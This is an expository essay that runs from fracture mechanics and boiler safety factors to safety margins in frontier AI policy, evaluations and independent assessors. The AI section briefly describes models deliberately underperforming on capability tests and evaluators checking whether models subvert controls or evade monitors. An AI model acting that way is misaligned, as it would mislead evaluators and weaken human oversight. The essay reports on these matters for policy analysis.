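Steel can also break at a low stress with no chemical attack. During the Second World War, American shipyards welded merchant ships instead of riveting them. On January 16, 1943, the new tanker Schenectady broke almost in two while moored in calm water at Portland, Oregon. The calculated stress in its deck was about 10,000 psi, roughly a sixth of the steel's tensile strength. By 1946, investigators had found fractures, many of them minor, in nearly 1,000 of about 4,700 welded merchant ships.

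The worst cases usually combined three conditions: cold weather, a sharp corner (such as the corner of a square hatch) or weld flaw where the crack started, and a welded hull. A welded hull was one continuous piece of steel, so a crack could run across it, whereas in a riveted hull it would often have stopped at the edge of a plate.

The tensile test had not revealed the danger, because testers pulled a smooth bar slowly in a warm room. A better test breaks a small notched bar with a swinging hammer and measures the energy the bar absorbs. The same steel may absorb a great deal when warm and very little when cold. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, showed that this change with temperature, not welding as such, made the ships' plates brittle. Plates where fractures had started generally absorbed less energy than plates where fractures had stopped.

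Shipyards rounded the hatch corners and riveted straps along the hulls to limit how far a crack could run. Later specifications called for steel that stayed tough in the cold. None of these remedies depended on a lower average stress in the deck.

Boiler plate is normally hot when it is under pressure, which protects it from this kind of fracture. The exception is the hydrostatic test, when the boiler is full of cold water.

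### Griffith's energy argument

The weakness of metals had long puzzled engineers. According to Thomson, strengths calculated from the forces between atoms were far higher than any measured in tests. Alan Griffith, an engineer at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, published the explanation in 1921. Real materials contain cracks, and a crack can grow if its growth releases at least as much energy as it consumes.

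A stretched plate stores energy, like a spring. Suppose a crack of length 2*a* runs through a wide plate under a uniform stress σ. The metal on either side of the crack goes slack and gives up energy. For each unit of plate thickness,

energy released = πσ²*a*² / *E*

where *E* is the stiffness of the material. But making the crack also takes energy, because it creates two new surfaces, each of length 2*a*. If each unit of surface costs an energy γ,

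energy needed = 4*a*γ

The energy released grows with the square of the crack's length, while the energy needed grows only in proportion to it. A short crack therefore stays where it is, since growing would cost more than it released. Beyond a critical length, each further bit of growth releases more energy than it uses, and the crack runs by itself. The two rates are equal when 2πσ²*a* / *E* = 4γ, so the stress at which a crack starts to run is

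σ = √(2*E*γ / π*a*)

A plate therefore has no single breaking stress. If the crack is four times as long, half the stress will make it run.

Griffith tested the idea on glass, where it worked well, but it fails badly for steel. Creating a square meter of bare iron surface takes about 2 joules. At an assumed boiler pressure of 80 psi, the stress in the Brockton shell would have been 7,680 psi. These figures give a critical crack length of only about a fifth of a millimeter, which would mean that almost every boiler ever built should have burst.

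### Irwin and fracture toughness

Steel does better than this because the metal at the tip of a crack stretches before it tears, which absorbs thousands of times more energy than forming the crack's new surfaces does. Nobody could calculate that energy from the properties of atoms, but George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory showed in the 1950s that engineers could measure and use it.

He described the stress near the tip of a crack with a single number, the stress intensity:

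K = σ√(π*a*)

Here K is the stress intensity, σ is the stress in the plate well away from the crack, and *a* is half the length of a crack running through the plate's full thickness. With σ in megapascals (MPa) and *a* in meters, K is in MPa√m. One megapascal is 145 psi. Other crack shapes need a multiplying factor, which engineers have since worked out for hundreds of cases.

The crack runs when K reaches the steel's fracture toughness. Laboratories measure toughness by cutting a sharp crack of known length in a sample and loading the sample until the crack runs. As Thomson explains, the result generally does not depend on the size of the crack, so a measurement on a small sample can predict the behavior of a large vessel. Irwin also showed that his approach agrees with Griffith's, since K² / *E* equals the energy released per unit area of new crack. For steel with a toughness of 50 MPa√m,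 that is about 12,000 joules per square meter, some 3,000 times the energy needed to create the bare surfaces.

The method works best when only a small region near the crack tip stretches permanently. If the steel is very tough, the remaining metal may stretch and tear all the way across before K reaches the critical value. In about 1980 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board developed a procedure called R6 that covers both kinds of failure. An engineer calculates how close the cracked part is to brittle fracture and how close it is to general stretching, then plots the two numbers as a point on a diagram. A curve on the diagram, checked against tests on cracked samples, separates safe points from unsafe ones.

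### The Brockton shell as a cracked plate

These ideas help explain what a safety factor of five could do for the Brockton boiler. By the earlier calculation, a long, even crack breaks through at 80 psi when it reaches about 86 percent of the plate's thickness, but we can't tell from this whether the boiler then leaks or explodes.

Suppose the crack has just broken through, the plate stress is 7,680 psi, or 53 MPa, and the steel's toughness is 50 MPa√m. Setting K equal to the toughness gives

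*a* = (50 / 53)² / π = 0.28 m

The whole crack is twice as long, about 0.57 meters, or 22 inches. Each course of the shell was about 1.3 meters wide. If a shorter crack breaks through the shell wall, steam escapes and someone may notice. A longer one runs along the seam at once and opens the course.

The real critical length was probably shorter, because this calculation treats the shell as a flat plate. In a cylinder, the steam pushes the edges of a lengthwise crack outward, which opens it further. A standard correction multiplies K by √(1 + 1.61*a*² / *Rt*), where *R* is the shell's radius and *t* is its thickness. For Brockton, this reduces the critical length from 0.57 meters to 0.20 meters.

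| Working pressure, psi | Safety factor | Depth at which a long crack breaks through | Critical length, flat plate | Critical length, curved shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 93 percent | 2.3 m | 0.35 m |
| 80 | 5 | 86 percent | 0.57 m | 0.20 m |
| 100 | 4 | 83 percent | 0.36 m | 0.16 m |

The toughness is a bigger uncertainty, because the value of 50 is an assumption and not a measurement of steel made in 1891. Steam at 80 psi heats the plate to about 324°F, and boiler steel that hot usually has a toughness well above 50, so a running boiler could probably have held a longer crack. If the toughness were 100, the critical length in the curved shell would rise to 0.35 meters. The calculation also ignores the bending at the lap, the stiffness of the second plate and any stress left by hammering or riveting, so it can't be used to reconstruct the explosion.

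Even so, it shows why lap cracks were so dangerous. They grew along the whole seam before they broke through. The crack that destroyed another boiler in January 1905 was about five feet (1.5 meters) long, and the one at Thornton ran from end to end. Both were several times the critical lengths for the curved Brockton shell. A shorter crack might have leaked before the boiler burst, but these were probably too long for that by the time they broke through.

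### Slower growth without a warning

A larger safety factor greatly slows the growth of a crack before it breaks through. In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris found that the distance a crack grows in each loading cycle depends on how much K rises and falls. For many steels, the growth is roughly proportional to the cube of that change, so halving the working pressure cuts it to about an eighth. Engineers didn't need Griffith's or Irwin's work to benefit from this, because a boiler with a larger safety factor lasted longer.

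The same relation shows why the margin gives no warning. Suppose a crack starts at 5 percent of the plate's thickness and the plate fails when the crack reaches 86 percent. If K rises with the square root of the depth, 90 percent of the cycles pass before the crack is halfway through the plate. In a boiler that failed after 13 years of steady use, the crack would have reached the halfway point only about fifteen months before the failure. At that point, the average stress in the remaining metal would still have been less than a third of its tensile strength. Real cracks speed up even more toward the end because the remaining metal bends.

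Throughout this time, the boiler looks and behaves as it always has, with no bulging plates or change in the gauge reading. An owner who has run it for twelve years without trouble may think a large margin remains when most of it has gone. Aircraft have failed in the same way. According to Thomson, two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, each after about a thousand cycles of cabin pressure, because stress at a square-cornered window had started fatigue cracks.

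A pressure test can be just as misleading. In 1966 workers at Cockenzie power station in Scotland were using cold water to test a new steam drum with a wall 14 centimeters thick. It had passed six tests, and four of the test cycles had reached about 4,100 psi, one and a half times its working pressure. In the seventh test it broke at about 3,980 psi, and a piece some five meters long tore away. Nobody was seriously hurt, because the drum held cold water rather than steam.

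The cause was a crack 33 centimeters long and 9 centimeters deep, next to a replacement pipe connection. Heat treatment at the factory had discolored the faces of the crack, so it had existed before the drum left the maker. Inspectors had tested the welds with ultrasonic and magnetic methods during manufacture and reported them clear. Thomson points out that if the drum had survived one more test, it would have gone into service, where it could have failed in an explosion of hot steam. Irwin's formula, using the depth of the crack for *a* and the average stress in the wall, gives a K of about 86 MPa√m at failure. This figure is only approximate because the pipe connection raised the local stress.

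### From five to 2.4

While researchers were learning how cracks spread, ASME was reducing the safety factor. In the modern code, designers divide the steel's tensile strength by a fixed number to find the highest stress they may use. The main changes were:

| Date | Divisor | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 5 | New power boilers |
| Second World War, then generally in the 1950s | 4 | Power boilers and ordinary pressure vessels |
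| 1968 | 3 | Pressure vessels designed by detailed stress analysis, under a separate part of the code called Division 2 |
| 1998 to 1999 | 3.5 | Power boilers and ordinary pressure vessels |
| 2007 | 2.4 | Vessels under the rewritten Division 2 |

A boiler built today therefore has a nominal factor of 3.5, not 2.4. According to a history by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder, reprinted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ASME first allowed the factor of 3.5 before 1999, in mid-1998, through special rulings for a limited group of materials. Some states were slow to accept these rulings until the new allowable stresses entered the code itself.

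The divisors also overstate the reduction, because the code has a second limit. Designers may not normally stress the steel beyond two-thirds of its yield strength, the stress at which it begins to stretch permanently. Whichever limit is lower applies. For a common modern plate with a tensile strength of 70,000 psi and a yield strength of 38,000, the results are:

| Divisor | Tensile limit, psi | Yield limit, psi | Factor the designer actually gets |
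|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,000 | 25,333 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 17,500 | 25,333 | 4.0 |
| 3.5 | 20,000 | 25,333 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 23,333 | 25,333 | 3.0 |
| 2.4 | 29,167 | 25,333 | 2.8 |

Under the last rule, steel that only just met the 1914 specification would still need a safety factor of at least 3.0, because it could begin to stretch permanently at half its tensile strength. In the late 1970s, ASME also began raising the yield limit from five-eighths of the yield strength to two-thirds.

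The higher stresses still made cracks more dangerous. In a flat plate, the critical crack length is inversely proportional to the square of the stress. Reducing the safety factor from 5 to 3.5 raises the stress by 43 percent, which halves the critical length and makes a given crack grow almost three times as fast. To keep the same critical length, the steel must be 43 percent tougher. Inspectors would also have to find smaller cracks, or inspect more often, to keep the same protection against crack growth.

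### What made the cuts possible

The wartime cut saved a fifth of the steel in a simple shell. Welding had already made much larger savings possible. Thomson dates the first heavy-walled pressure vessel made entirely by welding to 1925, and in the 1930s inspectors began using radiation to photograph the inside of welds. If a designer can use those pictures to justify treating a welded seam as being as strong as the plate, he no longer has to allow for the strength lost to rivet holes. A welded shell with a factor of four can then be 30 percent thinner than a riveted shell with a factor of five and a joint efficiency of 87.5 percent.

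Welding also removed the lap, the punched hole and the gaps where caustic water concentrated. Straub had recommended seamless drums to avoid those gaps. But welding introduced new flaws, such as cracks beside the weld and stress locked in as the metal cooled. Makers learned to relieve this stress by heating the finished vessel.

Division 2 allowed a safety factor of three in return for a more thorough design. The ordinary rules mostly require a designer to calculate how thick the wall must be, while Division 2 also requires examining the bending near openings and supports and checking whether repeated loading could start cracks. In the 1970s, engineers at the University of Kansas tested vessels made to these rules until they burst. The theoretical margins for the test vessels were 2.8 to 3.2, close to the nominal three. These figures applied to vessels without sharp notches, so they support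 the strength calculation but are little evidence of how cracked vessels would perform.

Bernstein and Yoder say ASME cut the factor to 3.5 because of better methods of analysis, more reliable inspection, the quality-control systems it began requiring in 1973, and a long record of satisfactory service. In 1996 ASME's committees asked the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a closely associated group, whether a lower factor would be safe. The council reviewed the improvements since the early 1940s and reported in favor of lowering it.

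Toughness tests also accompanied the lower safety factors. The code now requires many steels to pass a version of the swinging-hammer test at the lowest temperature they will meet in service. Testers can also measure how far the broken bar has spread sideways, since tough steel spreads more. According to Oak Ridge, the 2021 edition of Division 2 required about 30 percent more spread from many carbon and low-alloy steels than the 2007 edition had. ASME therefore tightened this requirement some years after lowering the factor to 2.4.

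Oak Ridge notes that the rules for power boilers and ordinary pressure vessels still do not account for fatigue. The code also still has no rule for calculating the true bursting pressure, so a designer cannot use it to work out a particular vessel's real margin. The safety factor of 2.4 still has to cover uncertainties in materials, loads, welding and shape that are "difficult to quantify".

Regulators did not apply the lower factors to old boilers. The Unified Facilities Criteria (2003), a set of rules for American military buildings, required a factor of at least 4.5 for most boilers already in service, and six for second-hand boilers with lap seams.

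State officials faced the same question when ASME adopted 3.5. According to the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations*, the new factor raised most permitted stresses by about 12.5 percent. The board foresaw that owners would use the higher limits to justify raising a vessel's pressure, or keeping it in service after its walls had worn thin. It ruled that an existing vessel must keep the stress limit of the code it was built under, and unanimously confirmed this in 2007. The ruling makes sense because the lower safety factor depended on manufacturing improvements that an older vessel may lack.

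### Did savings drive the cuts?

Bruce Babcock, whose research on old boilers Jim Templin cited in the dispute over punched holes, objects that savings drove the reductions. Bernstein and Yoder largely confirm this motive. They say ASME adopted the factor of four to save steel. The later cut followed complaints that American makers were losing business abroad, where most countries based their limits on yield strength alone and allowed thinner walls.

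The timing of the first cut also supports Babcock. ASME made it in the early 1940s, while welded ships were breaking at low stresses and more than a decade before Irwin's work on toughness. Engineers could point to better steel and welds, but they could not calculate how the higher stress would affect a cracked vessel. They relied on experience, much as the 1914 committee had.

His objection is weaker against the later cuts, because by the 1990s engineers could measure toughness, calculate critical crack lengths and search welds for flaws. A cut can save money and still be safe. An unnecessarily thick wall is harder to weld soundly and more prone to brittle fracture. It also develops larger temperature differences as the vessel heats up, which adds to the stress.

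The long safety record cited for each cut came from vessels built with the old factor, so it showed that the old factor was large enough, but not that a smaller one would be. The National Board's figures for 1992 to 2001 don't show whether 3.5 is large enough either, because few vessels in those years had that factor. A fair test would compare failure rates for similar vessels of the same age built under each factor.

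### Safety factors or probabilities

In the 1940s the engineer Alfred Freudenthal and others began to argue that designers should aim for a stated probability of failure. Loads and strengths both vary, but if engineers know how each is distributed, they can calculate how often a load will exceed a strength and choose a thickness that makes this rare enough. A safety factor alone doesn't give the probability of failure, since vessels with the same factor can have very different risks.

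This approach is weakest at the extremes, where the failures are. In the earlier example, the boilers' strengths averaged five times their working pressure, with a standard deviation of 30 percent, and a bell curve implied that about four in a thousand would burst. If the average and standard deviation stay the same but the logarithms of the strengths follow a bell curve, about five in a hundred million would burst, some 80,000 times fewer. The second assumption is at least as reasonable as the first, because strength can't be negative.

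Ordinary strength tests might not distinguish these two curves, because most samples would fall near the average. Checking a very low failure rate directly is even harder. Being 95 percent confident that no more than one boiler in a million fails each year would require about three million boiler-years without a failure, all from boilers of similar design and use.

A more basic problem is that risk calculations omit unknown causes. An engineer in 1910 might have measured thousands of plates and seams and calculated a very low risk for a new boiler at the University of Illinois, without accounting for the well water that caused cracks there. A safety factor did not prevent those cracks either, but at least it was not presented as a measured risk. Defenders of safety factors can fairly say that a simple rule is easier to check and harder to manipulate than a long calculation with many assumptions.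 Critics can reply that the rule is less simple than it looks, because someone still has to choose the number, and steel shortages and foreign competition have influenced that choice.

In 1986 the American Institute of Steel Construction published rules for buildings with separate factors for different loads and for the strength of each kind of part. Its experts used probability to choose the factors, aiming for fairly even reliability, but a designer still only has to multiply the loads and strengths by their factors and compare the results. Pressure-vessel engineers have moved more slowly toward this approach, and the case for a factor of 3.5 rested on a review of technology and experience.

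For nuclear reactors, British engineers wanted more than a safety factor or a general accident rate. According to Thomson, a reactor's operator must show three things about its pressure vessel: that inspection would have found any crack above a certain size, that the smallest crack that could burst the vessel is much larger than that, and that a crack too small to find could not grow to the dangerous size during the vessel's life. Each step uses testable numbers, including toughness, stress and the rate of crack growth. The margin is now the difference in size between the smallest crack an inspector can find and the smallest that would burst the vessel, so it depends on how reliable the inspection is. At Cockenzie, inspectors had missed a crack 9 centimeters deep.

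## Safety margins in AI rules and company frameworks, 2023 to 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier AI, also depend on inspections that can miss what they are meant to find. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. Testers might give a model hacking tools and see whether it can break into a well-defended computer network without help. They try to draw out its best performance, because an attacker would do the same. If they give it poor instructions or too little time, it will seem less capable than it is.

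A model might also underperform on purpose. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a risk and compares it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or a company's own framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, describes one in use. OpenAI had already announced that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. After more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first time it had given a model that rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, but the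 rating required stronger safeguards.

An AI safety margin is a deliberate gap between the point at which developers must act and the point at which they expect danger. If a company's threshold is set at the point of danger, a test that slightly underestimates the danger will make the company act too late. One way to create a margin is to set an early-warning level below the threshold. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework did this with "alert thresholds", meant to catch a model that might become dangerous before the next round of tests. OpenAI's early announcement about Astra served a similar purpose, because it gave notice before the testing was complete.

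### The margin in the European code

The European Union has put a safety margin in writing. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of society-wide harm. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to carry out those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, runs a website that reproduces the part about severe dangers, the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

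Under the code, a company divides each systemic risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Before releasing a model, it estimates the risks and decides whether they are acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

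Measure 4.1 states what the margin must do. It must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of three things. Each has a rough counterpart among the boiler faults described earlier:

| What may be uncertain | Example in the code | Similar boiler fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment | Rust thins the plate after an inspection |
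| Assessments of risk | Tests fail to draw out the model's full ability, or similar assessments have been inaccurate | The steam gauge reads low |
| Safeguards | Someone circumvents, disables or subverts them | The fireman tightens the safety valve's spring |

The code gives no number for the margin and no method for calculating one. It also lets a company express a risk in words, such as "moderate", and nobody can measure a margin below a level defined that way.

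CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that AI companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must fix their criteria in advance, though, so they can't relax them just before a release. Boilermakers, by contrast, applied a factor of five chosen by ASME's committee. Under Measure 7.2, an AI company must send the EU's AI Office the details of its safety margins, its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

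Under Measure 4.2, a company may not proceed if the risks are not acceptable. It must withhold, restrict or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess it again. The same applies when the company can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, which creates a margin in time. For example, a company that expects to reach the next tier in nine months and needs six months to build the safeguards has three months to spare. If its models improve 1.5 times as fast as it forecast, it will reach the tier in six months and have no time to spare.

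### A safety factor borrowed from engineering

Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalog as material for AI standards and put its entries in the public domain so that officials could copy them. One entry advises developers to demonstrate a "margin of safety" between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous abilities. They equate this margin with the engineer's safety factor, citing fasteners on critical structures, where a factor of four or more is common.

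They also describe what engineers do when such a large margin is impractical. They inspect more often, control manufacturing more tightly, or make more pessimistic assumptions about the worst case. ASME did much the same when it allowed thinner walls in return for better analysis and inspection.

The catalog gives no figure for AI. It suggests tracking the margin through a model's performance on parts of a dangerous task, or on easier substitutes for it. A simple calculation shows why a ratio of such scores is hard to interpret. Suppose a dangerous job has five steps, all of which must succeed, and that success at one step does not affect the others:

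| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing the whole job |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 8 percent |
| 80 percent | 33 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 percent |

The chance of completing the job rises more than sevenfold when the score on each part rises by half, from 60 to 90 percent. Stress in a boiler shell, by contrast, rises in proportion to pressure, so a factor of two means the same at 50 psi as at 100.

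Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, engineers in established fields may simply look up an acceptable value in an approved standard, but there is no such option for the newest AI models.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The closest AI counterpart to the boiler code's factor of five is in the first Responsible Scaling Policy from the AI company Anthropic, published in September 2023. The policy expressed its margin in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Anthropic measured "effective" compute, which also counts improvements in training methods. The policy is usually said to have set a sixfold buffer and a test at every fourfold increase, but these figures are unconfirmed.

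Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the warning test should trip at 100 units. But the company runs the test only at intervals. If it happens to test the model at 99 units, the model passes. The next test comes at four times that amount, or 396 units. The warning trips then, with only a factor of 600 / 396, or about 1.5, left before the danger point. In general,

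smallest margin left = buffer / interval between tests

For a sixfold buffer, the result depends heavily on how often the company tests:

| Company tests after compute has grown by a factor of | Smallest margin left |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 (none) |
| 8 | 0.75 (danger already passed) |

The worst case is unlikely. If the warning level is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between two tests, the company would have a margin of at least three in half of all cases.

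In the worst case, though, the remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover every other error. Suppose weak testing makes the warning trip at 150 units instead of 100. A model tested at 149 units would pass, and the next test would come at 596, when almost none of the margin would be left. Better tools and instructions can also make a finished model more capable without more training, and a buffer measured in training compute does not account for that.

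The buffer had to be larger than a factor of four, or training could have crossed it between two tests. That requirement does not explain the choice of six over five or ten, which was arbitrary in the same way as ASME's factor of five.

The compute buffer protected people only if somebody ran the test on schedule and then stopped training. A boiler's safety factor, by contrast, applies all the time, because the safety valve holds the pressure down even when nobody is watching.

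In October 2024, Anthropic reportedly replaced the fixed buffer with forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. The revised policy kept a fourfold increase as one reason to run a full set of tests. Unlike the buffer, forecasts can allow for new tools and methods, but they are harder for an outsider to check than a ratio of six.

### A warning level that may have been crossed

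By 2026 Anthropic had an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI, a danger that training compute does not measure well. The company covers this danger in the Risk Reports it publishes from time to time. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

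The estimate in the private version was less certain. Its central value was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also considered a factor above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to the private report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

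These two judgments are compatible, since a warning level is meant to be reached while the risk is still low. The harder problem is that METR and the company had seen much of the same evidence and still could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold. An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5 percent below two, and its uncertainty is surely much larger than that. Similarly, an inspector whose gauge might be off by ten pounds could not certify that a boiler was one pound below its limit.

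METR revisited the question in October and found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the increase came from using AI in research. Anthropic broadly agreed.

### Limits on training compute

Some AI laws use a numerical threshold to identify models that may pose serious risks, which is different from a safety margin. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 790 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about 29 days.

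The limit of 10²⁵ training operations determines who must follow certain rules. The boiler code had similar limits, such as the 36-inch diameter above which a power boiler needed a butt-strap joint. Nobody expects a model to become dangerous at exactly 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with half as many does not have a safety factor of two.

A company may still release a model that crosses the limit, but it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A company that has signed the code must also finalize its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

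California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, sets its limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. As passed, it requires developers above the limit to publish a report on each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the European presumption but not the Californian law. The gap between the limits reflects a disagreement about whom to regulate, not how close such a model is to causing harm.

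Limits of this kind also become outdated quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter had assumed its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the limit, adding capability tests, or making it easier for companies to contest the presumption.

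### Assessors inside the companies

A safety margin that a company sets for itself is worth more if someone else can check the measurements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish all safety-relevant information, because some would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders could examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

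*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. The team's access and its right to publish both go beyond earlier arrangements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms. They based it only on the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to block it. Anthropic did not block the review or remove anything from it.

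Anthropic used its right to remove information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions about risk freely. METR was also allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

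A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Outsiders can therefore see METR's verdict and know that material is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the evidence shows.

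OpenAI announced its own program a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They have narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception and similar behavior. The published terms compare as follows:

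| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Within an agreed scope | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on any further requests |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
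| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether the company removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How the removals affected its conclusions | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the restrictions affected its conclusions |

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also faces a limit on publishing what OpenAI employees tell its team. It can publish such information only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

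The restriction on internal models is the most serious of these limits, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased and its staff may already be using them. Transluce will examine at least one such model but can't publish the results. It will send its complete findings to the company's overseers on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed the terms do not meet Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's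 researchers.

Even limited access could uncover faults. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will examine the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will look for unintended behavior, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. It has already helped stress-test OpenAI's monitoring, and the two have preliminarily agreed to do so again.

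METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either. This removes one reason to please the company. But unlike an insurer such as Hartford, which had to pay when a boiler it had passed blew up, an unpaid assessor that misses a danger loses only its reputation. Assessors also depend on the companies for future access.

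### Auditors, and the power to refuse

According to Anthropic, other companies also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would break a promise but not the law. OpenAI says its four assessors fulfill its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. The accord evidently does not require companies to give outsiders the access that METR has at Anthropic.

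Companies also have some control over when findings appear. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw that criminals could use. For independent evaluators covered by the European code, a company may not delay or block findings for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. It also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the company's published rules on disclosure. It must give the evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

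Publishing a finding is still much weaker than refusing a certificate. In California, nobody could lawfully run a boiler without an inspector's certificate, but a company doesn't need one from METR, Apollo Research or Transluce to release a model. If these groups find a serious danger, they can tell the company, and in some cases its board and the public, but the company decides what to do.

The European code bars a company from proceeding when it judges the risks unacceptable. This makes the company its own inspector, much like the California firms that employed people to inspect their own boilers. Article 93 of the AI Act gives an outside authority, the Commission, the power to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. This is the closest these rules come to the boiler inspector's power, but the Commission has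 to intervene to stop a model, while a boiler could not be used until an inspector had approved it.

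## Whether crude margins could work for AI systems

Boiler rules probably saved lives long before anyone could explain how cracks spread through steel. Engineers pulled plate apart in testing machines, divided its strength by a number that experience had shown to be large enough, and banned the joints that kept failing. The rules worked even though some of the engineers' explanations were wrong. Butt straps were the right remedy for lap cracks, for example, even though Hartford blamed the cracks on hammering. If legislatures had insisted on understanding fracture first, they would have left boilers unregulated until the 1950s. By the same reasoning, governments could limit AI systems without waiting for a theory of how they fail.

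Crude margins would be difficult to apply to many dangers from AI because nobody has a calculation to add the margin to. Boiler engineers had one that mostly worked, and their margin covered its gaps. They could not calculate what a crack would do, but they knew that steam pressure pulled the plates apart, and they could read the pressure on a gauge and measure the pull that broke a plate.

### Steam engines and software

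Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software accidents, compared steam engines with software in her 1994 article *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. Computers had caused few accidents by then, which she attributed to engineers' restraint in letting them control dangerous equipment. She noted that engineers were quickly giving computers more of this control as the economic benefits became clear.

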